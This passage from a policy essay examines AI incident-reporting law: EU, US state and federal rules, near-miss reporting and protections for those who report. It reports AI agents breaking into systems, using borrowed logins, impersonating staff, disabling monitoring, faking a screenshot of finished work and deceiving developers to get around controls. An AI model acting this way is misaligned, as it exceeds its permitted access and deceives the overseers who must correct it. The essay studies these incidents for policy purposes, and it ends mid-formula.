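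The official guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka's page, which already gives the new dates, still describes the guidance as a draft.

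### General-purpose models

The Omnibus did not delay the separate duties for general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine these developers until a year later, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

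The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but a voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose models does. Its limits range from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model. The Commission has published a template for the reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

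OpenAI has already told the EU's AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the break-in reportable under the Act but doubt that future ones will be. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

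### Critical safety incidents in American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". California and New York define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A business that only uses such a model has no duty to report under these laws, however serious the event.

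California's definition has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring it out

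Under New York's law, too, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also have a listed cause, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

The thresholds are uneven. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person is injured, but probably not if the model destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody. Deception is the only category that can apply before any harm occurs, so even these laws do not fully follow the view that only serious harm should be reportable.

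California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect a year later. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer either determines that an incident happened or learns facts that make this a reasonable belief. All frontier developers must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

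New York must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A deployer could presumably use it, but only for an event that meets the same high threshold.

### The federal government

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists some general laws that still apply to companies that use AI. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when certain personal data has been exposed. If the purchasing agent had leaked employees' bank details, the manufacturer might have had to tell those employees. These laws concern the leak or the loss to investors, so the notice need not explain what the agent did.

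The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would create a federal reporting duty for frontier developers. Three of its four triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model's deception of its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control of a model. The bill would therefore make much more reportable than the state laws do, and it would override their incident-reporting rules. But it would impose no reporting duty on ordinary deployers, whom the states could still regulate. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

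The White House acted faster, though without a statute. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Hoefer writes that the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, then told developers to report incidents with their models immediately and to repair any damage promptly. It chose Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design the reporting process.

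The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. Their definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside the company. Hoefer points out that it excludes cases caused mainly by an instruction an attacker planted. The visa applications might well qualify as control incidents, but they would not have met a test of serious harm, because the department processed none of them and its systems were not compromised.

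### Whether anyone needs these reports

The main objection to the short list is that people would learn about such grave events anyway. If an AI system kills someone or shuts down a power grid, journalists and police will investigate, and lawsuits will probably follow. If companies must report only these events, the government may learn little from the reports that it could not read in a newspaper. Companies would not have to report the less visible failures, from which a regulator might learn how to prevent disasters.

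Defenders of the short list can reply that people may know about an event without knowing its cause. After Hugging Face published its account of the July break-in, outsiders had only the victim's side for five days, until OpenAI published its own account. A hospital may know that a patient died without knowing that a software update had changed the AI system's advice. Hoefer writes that a candid report can show what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A newspaper could take years to obtain that information, if it ever did.

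How well this reply works depends on what the law requires. The EU requires an investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action, and protects the evidence in the meantime. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Such a report might prompt an official to ask good questions, but it would not explain much by itself.

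A deadline helps mainly when a company knows about an incident but is slow to disclose it. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If a 72-hour rule had covered the event, the police might have heard a few days sooner, but most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

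## The view that near misses and misbehaviour should be reportable

The opposing view is that companies should report what their AI systems did wrong even if it hurt nobody. That would include near misses, and also misbehaviour, such as getting around a restriction or lying about finished work, even when it is hard to say what harm could have followed. The purchasing agent's use of a borrowed login would count as both.

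A reporting law based on serious harm leaves out cases like one from October 2026. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff by name and job title. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one, twice. The agents harmed nobody, and Trajectory and Epoch both published accounts although no regulator required a report.

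### How common harmless failures are

The case for reporting near misses is that harmless failures are much more common than harmful ones and often have the same causes. For example, a nurse who picks up the wrong syringe has made the same mistake whether or not they notice in time. If this is right, a regulator that collects reports only of harmful failures misses most of the evidence.

Wei and Heim support the first claim with figures from medicine. In one hospital study, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events.

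The percentages come from a 2016 article by Mansouri and colleagues about MRI scanning at one large academic medical centre. Staff there reported about four harmless incidents for every harmful one, and more than 80 for every one that caused major harm. The estimate of up to 300 comes from a 2001 work on patient safety by Shojania and colleagues. The number may go back to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a ratio of 300 industrial accidents without injury to 29 minor injuries and one major injury.

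Other health care studies found the opposite pattern. At a South African hospital between 2018 and 2021, 145 of 200 reported incidents had harmed a patient and only 19 were near misses, according to *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*. *Differences between professionals’ views on patient safety culture* found that 18% of 3,755 reports from 2016 concerned near misses. Most of the reports came from long-term care, where falls are common. In medical imaging, *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff* puts near misses at only 26.3% of reports. It suggests that staff notice harm more easily and think it more important to report.

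These studies measure what people chose to report, and people often leave out near misses. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. Of the 1,551 who had seen a near miss in the past year, only 31% had formally reported one. Near misses are therefore probably more common than hospital reports suggest, but we can't tell from the reports how much more common. The studies also define their categories differently. The South African figures separate near misses from incidents that reached a patient but did no harm, while the 82% in the MRI study covers all harmless events.

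Wei and Heim apply the ratios to AI only conditionally, saying that near misses should be similarly valuable if AI incidents follow the pattern of other industries. Nobody has a comparable count for AI, and the ratio probably varies a lot between uses. A chatbot that invents refund terms may cost somebody money whenever a customer believes it, whereas an agent that exceeds its permissions may usually do no damage. Lawmakers shouldn't rely on any particular number, but the argument still holds if harmless failures are fairly common and share causes with the harmful ones.

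The claim about shared causes isn't always true either. Wei and Heim cite a 1999 article from the process industries for the finding that reducing near misses can also reduce harm. But a factory can prevent many slips and trips without making an explosion less likely.

### Why the argument is stronger for alignment failures

In an alignment failure, harmless and harmful events are more likely to share a cause. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a tendency to get around a refused permission may appear wherever the model runs. The damage depends largely on what each deployer has connected the model to. The manufacturer's agent bought the right supplies, but at another firm the stored login might have let the agent approve payments or delete customer records. One firm's harmless event is therefore a warning to others that use the same model, whereas a wet floor in one hospital is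 not a warning about the floors in another.

Suppose a model misuses a login once in every 10,000 tasks, and one misuse in 100 causes a serious loss. A firm that gives its agent 10,000 tasks a year would see about one misuse a year, almost certainly harmless, and might dismiss it as an oddity. Across 100 such firms, there would be about 100 misuses and one serious loss a year. If the law required firms to report only serious losses, an average of 99 harmless misuses would occur before the first report. If firms also reported just one in ten harmless misuses, the first report would come after about ten misuses.

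Several reports are also more useful than one. Wei and Heim point out that engineers can patch a security flaw, whereas an AI safety failure is probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. A developer trying to reproduce the manufacturer's case might run the same task 50 times and see nothing wrong. Reports from many firms would help it estimate how often the failure happens and under what conditions.

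Comparisons between firms have limits because a model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools, so the cause may lie in how the manufacturer set up its agent. But reports from other firms would help to settle this. If twenty firms with different set-ups see the same behaviour, the model is the most likely cause.

Tests before release provide some of this evidence. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a case from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model meant to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. This did no harm in a test, but a business that trusted the screenshot could have told its customers that the update was ready.

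### What would trigger a report

Existing state laws don't require companies to report most events of this kind. According to GovAI, California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout by an AI agent has yet clearly met it. GovAI's first recommendation is therefore to extend mandatory reporting to near misses.

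Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, propose that companies report the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, whether or not any harm occurred. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, because it revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or because it exposed a failure of safety or security. They object that current laws require a company to know too much before it reports. The state laws, for example, make deception reportable only if it involves a materially higher catastrophic risk, but officials may need the details in a report before anyone can judge that.

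Their test describes well what a regulator wants to know, but a company would struggle to apply it. The manufacturer can't tell whether officials have already heard that this model borrows logins. Vague rules also make evasion easier. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers, when regulators asked for documents about safety defects, denied that the problems were safety problems. One later recalled cars for the problems the regulator had identified. Arnold and Llerena want the law to let an agency write and revise detailed rules. The agency could then apply the test itself and give companies a list of reportable events.

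The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would give developers of certain models seven days to tell the Commerce Department if a model tries to get around controls, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down. Developers could face fines of up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). In Australia, after an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare statistics portal, a government review recommended that ministers "consider" mandatory reporting of events including "misaligned behaviour". The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), but it has agreed only to consider mandatory reporting.

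*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested after vetoing an AI safety bill, proposes a more cautious approach. Officials would begin with a narrow set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes risked "drowning signal in noise". They would then regularly review the reports they received and change the criteria as new risks appeared. But officials may not be able to tell from reports of harm which harmless events should also be reportable, so they would need another source for those.

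### Who would report

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that voluntary reports could be that other source. Developers would have a legal duty to report, while businesses and other users further down the supply chain could report if they wished. The manufacturer could therefore report, but would have little reason to. Voluntary schemes can fail even in an industry with a long history of safety rules. Wei and Heim describe a confidential system for reporting close calls on American railways. Only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

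The California proposal also contains an exemption under which a developer might not have to make mandatory reports if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary of the results. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for reporting near misses, because the most informative failures are often those that the tests missed.

GovAI and the Institute for Law and AI focus on frontier developers. Arnold and Llerena expect these companies to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, which they may run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. This is a good reason for a reporting duty to cover internal use. But if the duty applied only to developers, a borrowed login could be reportable at OpenAI but not at the manufacturer.

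Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, come closest to covering the manufacturer. In a memo responding to New York's law, they argue that reporting should extend across the whole chain of companies that deploy a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see what it does. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting duty on frontier developers alone would do little to reveal such a case.

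Matias and Zhang would also decide who should be covered by looking at how independently a system acts, where it is used and which tools it has, rather than how much computing power was used to train it. A small model that can spend a company's money might then matter more than a large one that only answers questions.

Neely is more hopeful about reporting without a legal duty. Insurers paid for ship inspections and electrical testing before governments regulated either, and he thinks AI companies could build a safety record in the same way. In his view, Trajectory and Epoch were candid partly because each knew the other would publish. The manufacturer doesn't face that pressure, because no outsider knows about its purchase order.

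### What a report would need to contain

A near miss leaves no damage to examine, so an investigator depends heavily on records. If the manufacturer deletes its logs, only a correct order in a colleague's name remains. The agent's own account won't help much either. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, can give the model an incentive to mislead investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this.

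Several of GovAI's recommendations address these problems. The law would specify which data developers must keep, and require more reliable ways to tell which agent took an action. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and somebody would check that they had fixed them and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. GovAI also recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

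These recommendations would make each report more useful but also more expensive. The developers GovAI has in mind can afford that, but a small manufacturer might not. Matias and Zhang want public infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and common standards for describing incidents. No such standards exist yet, so two firms could describe the same failure so differently that nobody would connect their reports.

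### How supporters would avoid a flood

A duty to report near misses and misbehaviour would be much like the banks' duty to report mere suspicion, which produces millions of reports a year. The ratios used to argue for near-miss reporting also suggest how many reports it could produce. If each of the 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025 had 300 harmless counterparts, companies would have nearly 110,000 more events to report. The true number could be far higher, because the database contains mostly incidents that reached the news.

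Wei and Heim support wider reporting but warn that a low threshold can flood a system with reports, especially if people use it for ordinary product complaints. Bommasani and colleagues, who also support wider reporting, cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be much greater.

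One remedy is to ask for less information at first. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting duty can cover more events if each report takes little work. When an urgent report would distract a company from containing the problem, the company could send a simple notice and provide the details later. Bommasani and colleagues would require more documentation for more severe incidents. The manufacturer might need only a few minutes to report which model was involved, what permission it lacked and what it did next.

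Short forms help the people who file reports more than the people who read them, and may encourage more filing, but they can omit the details that make a near miss informative. Wei and Heim note that near-miss reporting systems need details about the user and the user's exchanges with the AI system. As a sensible compromise, the company could keep its logs, and officials could request them only when a notice looked important or matched others.

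Companies could also report many events together. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events, which companies could anonymise and combine, and rapid reports for the most severe incidents. A large deployer might report each quarter how many tasks its agents performed and how often they used a login without permission. Officials could then compare the rate between models, which they can't do with separate reports. But a summary arrives late, and a new kind of failure could go unnoticed in a category called "other".

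Finally, an agency could stop collecting reports about a type of event once it understood the causes and had taken them into account. Arnold and Llerena expect some events to become less important this way. If the first ten reports of borrowed logins revealed a serious weakness in a model, for example, the next thousand would add little. The agency would still need to notice if a new model made the problem worse, perhaps by keeping the quarterly count.

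This remedy works only if officials use it. The Treasury has never raised its threshold for cash reports, and investigators who value the database have little reason to ask for a smaller one. Lawmakers could make each reporting category expire unless the agency justifies keeping it.

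## The view that reporters should be protected

A list of reportable events achieves little if the people who know about an event don't report it. Supporters of protection argue that people report their own mistakes only when it is safe, and that reports should therefore go to a body that cannot punish anyone.

At the manufacturer, the best witness is the employee whose login the purchasing agent used. She knows where she stored the password and may be the only person who can explain how the agent found it. But storing it there probably broke company policy, so she also has the most to lose by reporting it. Similarly, if the company tells the developer or a regulator what its agent did, it admits that it left a login within the agent's reach.

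The argument for protection is strongest for mistakes that nobody else would discover. A regulator that promises not to punish them gives up very little, because it would probably never have heard of them otherwise. It could instead threaten to fine companies for not reporting, but the threat is weak if nobody can tell that they had anything to report.

### How American pilots report their mistakes

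The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up in 1975. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from a pilots' association, traces it to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which revealed that people in aviation were not sharing information. Within months the FAA arranged for NASA to receive and analyse the reports, because it expected people to report more if the agency that punishes pilots never learned their names. The FAA still pays for the system but does not run it.

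The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure for handling reports. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude, with no other aircraft nearby. She describes the mistake on a form, which has a strip for her name and contact details. NASA's staff first check whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it to the FAA and to prosecutors or accident investigators, with the names still attached.

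Otherwise, they may contact her with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it to her without keeping a copy. They also delete anything in the report that could identify her or anyone else. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and alerts the FAA. It also regularly publishes what it learns from the reports. The staff include pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, but NASA says its analysts may not have a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

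The strip is the pilot's proof of filing. She needs it if the FAA hears about the climb from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. The FAA may not use her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her, but it may act on what the controller says. It may then formally find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

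- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was not competent to fly.
- No FAA enforcement action in the previous five years found that she had broken its rules.
- She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The pilot therefore has a selfish reason to report, and AOPA writes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver. This resembles a bank's defensive filing, but the pilot is describing her own mistake, whereas a bank is often guessing about a customer. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. Eisenbraun's law review article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* asked whether immunity was the vital part of the design. It is hard to tell because reporters get NASA's independence, the removal of names and the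 waiver together.

The waiver would need changes to suit deployers, because it protects people from the FAA's own penalties but not from lawsuits. The manufacturer has no licence to lose, and probably worries more about being sued by its customers.

### Compulsory reports without punishment

Voluntary reporting has gaps even where reporters are safe. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that relying on it in health care led to missing incidents and data that could not be compared. Lawmakers can require people to report and still protect them.

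The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and some other aviation workers to report many kinds of safety event, including near collisions, within 72 hours. They normally tell their employer, which then has 72 hours to inform the authorities. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send any preliminary analysis within 30 days. Voluntary channels take reports of other events.

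Authorities and employers may not use the reports to attribute blame or liability. A government must not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach of the law that it learns of only through a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not punish staff for what they reported, and staff who are punished can complain to a designated body. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The EU calls this balance "just culture".

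A European Commission review after five years found that there were more reports and that they were more complete, but that just culture had been difficult to put into practice. The regulation included both duties and protections, so the review doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

With the authority's agreement, small aviation organisations may use a simpler process and share the work of handling reports with similar organisations. A provision like this could also help small deployers.

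### What a safe harbour can cover

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a report, or what it reveals, against the reporter in specified ways. A company can be protected in one of these ways but not the others.

| Protection | What it would mean for the manufacturer | Whether banks have it for SARs |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity for the act of reporting | The developer could not sue it for breaking a confidentiality clause | Yes |
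| Immunity for the conduct reported | A regulator could not fine it for careless handling of passwords | No |
| Exclusion of the report from lawsuits | A customer who sued over a later loss could not obtain the report | Yes, but not for the underlying records |
| Secrecy from the public | Journalists and competitors could not obtain the report | Yes |
| Protection of staff who report over their employer's head | It could not dismiss the employee for going to a regulator | Yes, under a separate section of the law |

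Under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, a bank that reports a possible violation of law is not liable to any person for the report under federal law, state law or a contract. This immunity, known as the safe harbour, is meant to encourage reports (FinCEN, 2010). In 1997 a businessman, Palmer Stoutt, sued Banco Popular de Puerto Rico for defamation, malicious prosecution and unlawful arrest. The court ruled for the bank without a full trial because the safe harbour covered its report (FindLaw, *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico*). But courts have disagreed about how far the immunity reaches, according to Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018).

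The same statute does not prevent the government from suing or prosecuting a bank over its own part in a transaction that the bank reported.

A customer's lawyers generally cannot obtain the SAR either. Under FinCEN's *Disclosure Prohibited*, guidance for money services businesses, a firm that receives a private subpoena for a SAR must refuse to produce it and must notify FinCEN. Banks follow the same rule.

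The ban on telling the customer has a different purpose. A suspect who learned of a SAR could destroy evidence, move the money or flee, as Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains. Disclosure could also discourage banks from filing. But in September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that a bank may discuss the facts behind a SAR with a customer, even if she could guess from them that it had filed one. The bank could therefore ask the restaurant owner where her cash came from, but not tell her that it had reported her deposits.

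Reports of AI near misses would seldom need such a ban. The manufacturer has no suspect to warn, and the employee whose login the agent used should be told about the near miss. The distinction between a report and the facts behind it would still be useful, because lawmakers could keep the manufacturer's report out of court while leaving its logs available to people with a legal claim.

Staff need protection too, because a company's immunity doesn't help an employee whom the company wants to keep quiet. The U.S. Code (2020) provides incentives and protections for whistleblowers who report breaches of the bank reporting laws. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger. The manufacturer's employee would not qualify for protection under SB 53. General whistleblower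 laws often protect people who report a breach of the law, but an agent's use of the wrong login may not break the law.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

An industry group has proposed a system for AI similar to NASA's. On 4 August 2026 participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The exchange would collect reports in confidence, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

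Deployers could join, along with AI developers, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Governments could observe but would have no control. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists what members would report:

- an AI system entering or exploiting someone else's system without authorisation
- a breach of confidential information
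- an AI system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation
- certain near misses

A mistaken belief that the target was only a simulation would not remove the duty to report. The purchasing agent's case probably falls outside the main categories because the agent misused the manufacturer's own system, but it might count as a near miss.

Members would have to keep the agent's prompts, a trace of what it did, its calls to software tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. At the manufacturer, the records could show that the agent, not the employee, had placed the order.

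A member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the member would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. It would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative constraints allowed, and give an update on repairs within 90 days.

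SAFE lacks the waiver of penalties that encourages pilots to report to NASA. The FAA, which imposes those penalties, agreed to waive some of them for pilots who report. An industry alliance cannot make that promise for a regulator or a court, and the draft contains no formal safe harbour. A member would therefore risk publishing an account of its own failure while storing the evidence that an opponent in court would most want. By contrast, federal regulations in the eCFR give banks a safe harbour even when they share suspicions of money laundering only with one another.

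The evidence itself is also sensitive. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents that involve agents. The experts warned that reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system. Attackers would want a store of credentials and agent traces from many companies.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is relying on the existing habit of sharing information in cybersecurity, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance. In September the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments, and there has been no public sign since then that SAFE has begun to take reports.

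### The liability a reporter may fear

Companies might fear that candour about their AI's failures will expose them to lawsuits like the one California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought against OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). It wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

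Some of the state's material came from OpenAI itself. Boone writes that Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited OpenAI's later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI had released its six voluntary misalignment reports two months before the suit. A cautious lawyer might conclude that each disclosure provides evidence for a later lawsuit.

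But OpenAI would probably not have avoided the suit by saying less, because Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. The suit gives companies more reason to hide internal events that outsiders might never discover, such as the disabled monitoring.

A safe harbour like the banks' would not have blocked the case, because it does not restrict the government. A rule like the FAA's might have kept the monitoring failure out of the case if OpenAI had reported it in confidence instead of publishing it. The state could still have sued over the break-in, which it knew about from other sources.

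But keeping reports out of court would make it harder for the state to hold companies to account for misleading the public, because a company's own reports are some of the best evidence of what it knew. Bonta, for example, alleges that OpenAI promised safety while knowingly developing dangerous models.

### Whether companies could report and carry on

Critics of protection point to the FinCEN Files, an investigation by BuzzFeed News and more than 100 other news organisations, based partly on leaked SARs. In *Suspicious Activity Reports Were At The Heart Of The FinCEN Files*, Taggart summarises their complaint that a bank that reports a suspicious transaction can still process it and profit from it, "all but immunized from prosecution".

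This overstates the law, since the statute expressly allows prosecution. But filing a SAR doesn't oblige a bank to stop the transaction, and a bank that has filed can point out that it told the authorities. A deployer could do the same. If the purchasing agent saves money, the manufacturer might report each borrowed login and leave the agent running unchanged.

Lawmakers could respond by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. The manufacturer could then report safely without gaining permission to continue that conduct. But this protection is weaker if officials can use the report as a lead and collect the same facts elsewhere. The FAA avoids this problem by also promising not to use information derived from a report, and a deployer's lawyers would probably want the same promise.

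The protection could also exclude deliberate acts and repeated failures. Once the manufacturer has reported the problem, it knows about it, so leaving the agent's access unchanged starts to look deliberate. Repeated failures are harder to judge, because a firm that runs agents on thousands of tasks a day may see the same rare failure several times before the developer can fix it. If a second failure ended the protection, the firms with the most to report would lose it first. A better test would be whether the firm took reasonable steps after its first report, such as restricting the agent's access.

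IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, proposes both liability safe harbours for developers and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. GovAI's proposed trial of safe harbours could test whether arrangements like these lead companies to submit reports they would otherwise withhold.

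### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Secret reports make it harder for the public to judge companies and regulators. A business choosing a model could not learn how often that model misuses logins. A person harmed by an AI system might never discover that its deployer had already reported the same failure. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public-records law, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them. The public learned about the suspicious activity reports in the FinCEN Files only because someone leaked them.

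Supporters of confidentiality answer that authorities can publish summaries. Every EU country must publish an aviation safety review at least once a year, with anonymised information about the reports it received, the trends it found and the action it took. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents. Such summaries can show whether a regulator is acting on the reports, but they won't help an injured person prove a case.

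Anonymity is also harder to arrange for AI. An aviation report can give the type of aircraft without revealing the pilot, but naming an AI model usually identifies its developer, and the model's name is the fact that other deployers most need. When a deployer makes the report, a summary could name the model and withhold the deployer's name, because the developer is not the one who needs protection. This would not work when a developer reports on its own model. The developer would have to rely on limits on how the authorities and courts could use what it disclosed.

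## Whether penalties for silence cause a flood of reports

A government that wants more reports can make it riskier not to report, whether or not it also makes reporting safer. Many American bankers blamed fines for the growth in suspicious activity reports (SARs), but the yearly totals could not show whether they were right. To find out, economists have worked out how the threat of fines would change a bank's reporting, then looked for that behaviour in several countries.

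### How a fine can produce too many reports

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) names the problem after the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when he saw a real wolf. Its model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single transaction that may be money laundering. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 transactions are laundering.

The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, and it then either sees a warning sign or doesn't. Suppose this signal is right 80% of the time. Among 100 transactions, the bank will see a warning sign in 8 of the 10 that are laundering and in 18 of the 90 that are legitimate. If the bank sees a warning sign, the chance of laundering is 8 in 26, or about 31%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 2 in 74, or just under 3%.

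Next, the bank decides whether to report. It cannot report a transaction it did not monitor, because it would have nothing to put on the form.

The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows about its customer. It then chooses how hard to investigate, and investigates harder after an informative report. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting a legitimate transaction.

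Suppose that monitoring a transaction costs $100, filing a report costs another $100, and the government uncovers 5% of the laundering that the bank does not report. The bank's cheapest choice then depends on the fine:

- If the fine is below $31,500, the bank does not monitor, and accepts the risk of a fine. The government receives no reports.
- If the fine is between $31,500 and $74,000, the bank monitors and reports the 26 transactions with a warning sign. The government can concentrate on a group in which laundering is three times as common as usual.
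- If the fine is above $74,000, even a 3% chance of laundering is too risky to leave unreported, so the bank reports all 100 transactions. The reports now include every case of laundering, but they do not help the government find any of them.

As fines rise, prosecutions therefore increase at first, then fall back to the level they would have reached with no fines. Takáts calls this an "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. Very high fines are worse than none because the bank also pays for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody.

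### When no fine works

The middle range does not always exist. It exists only if

m ≤ (1 − α)(2δ − 1)c / (1 − δ)

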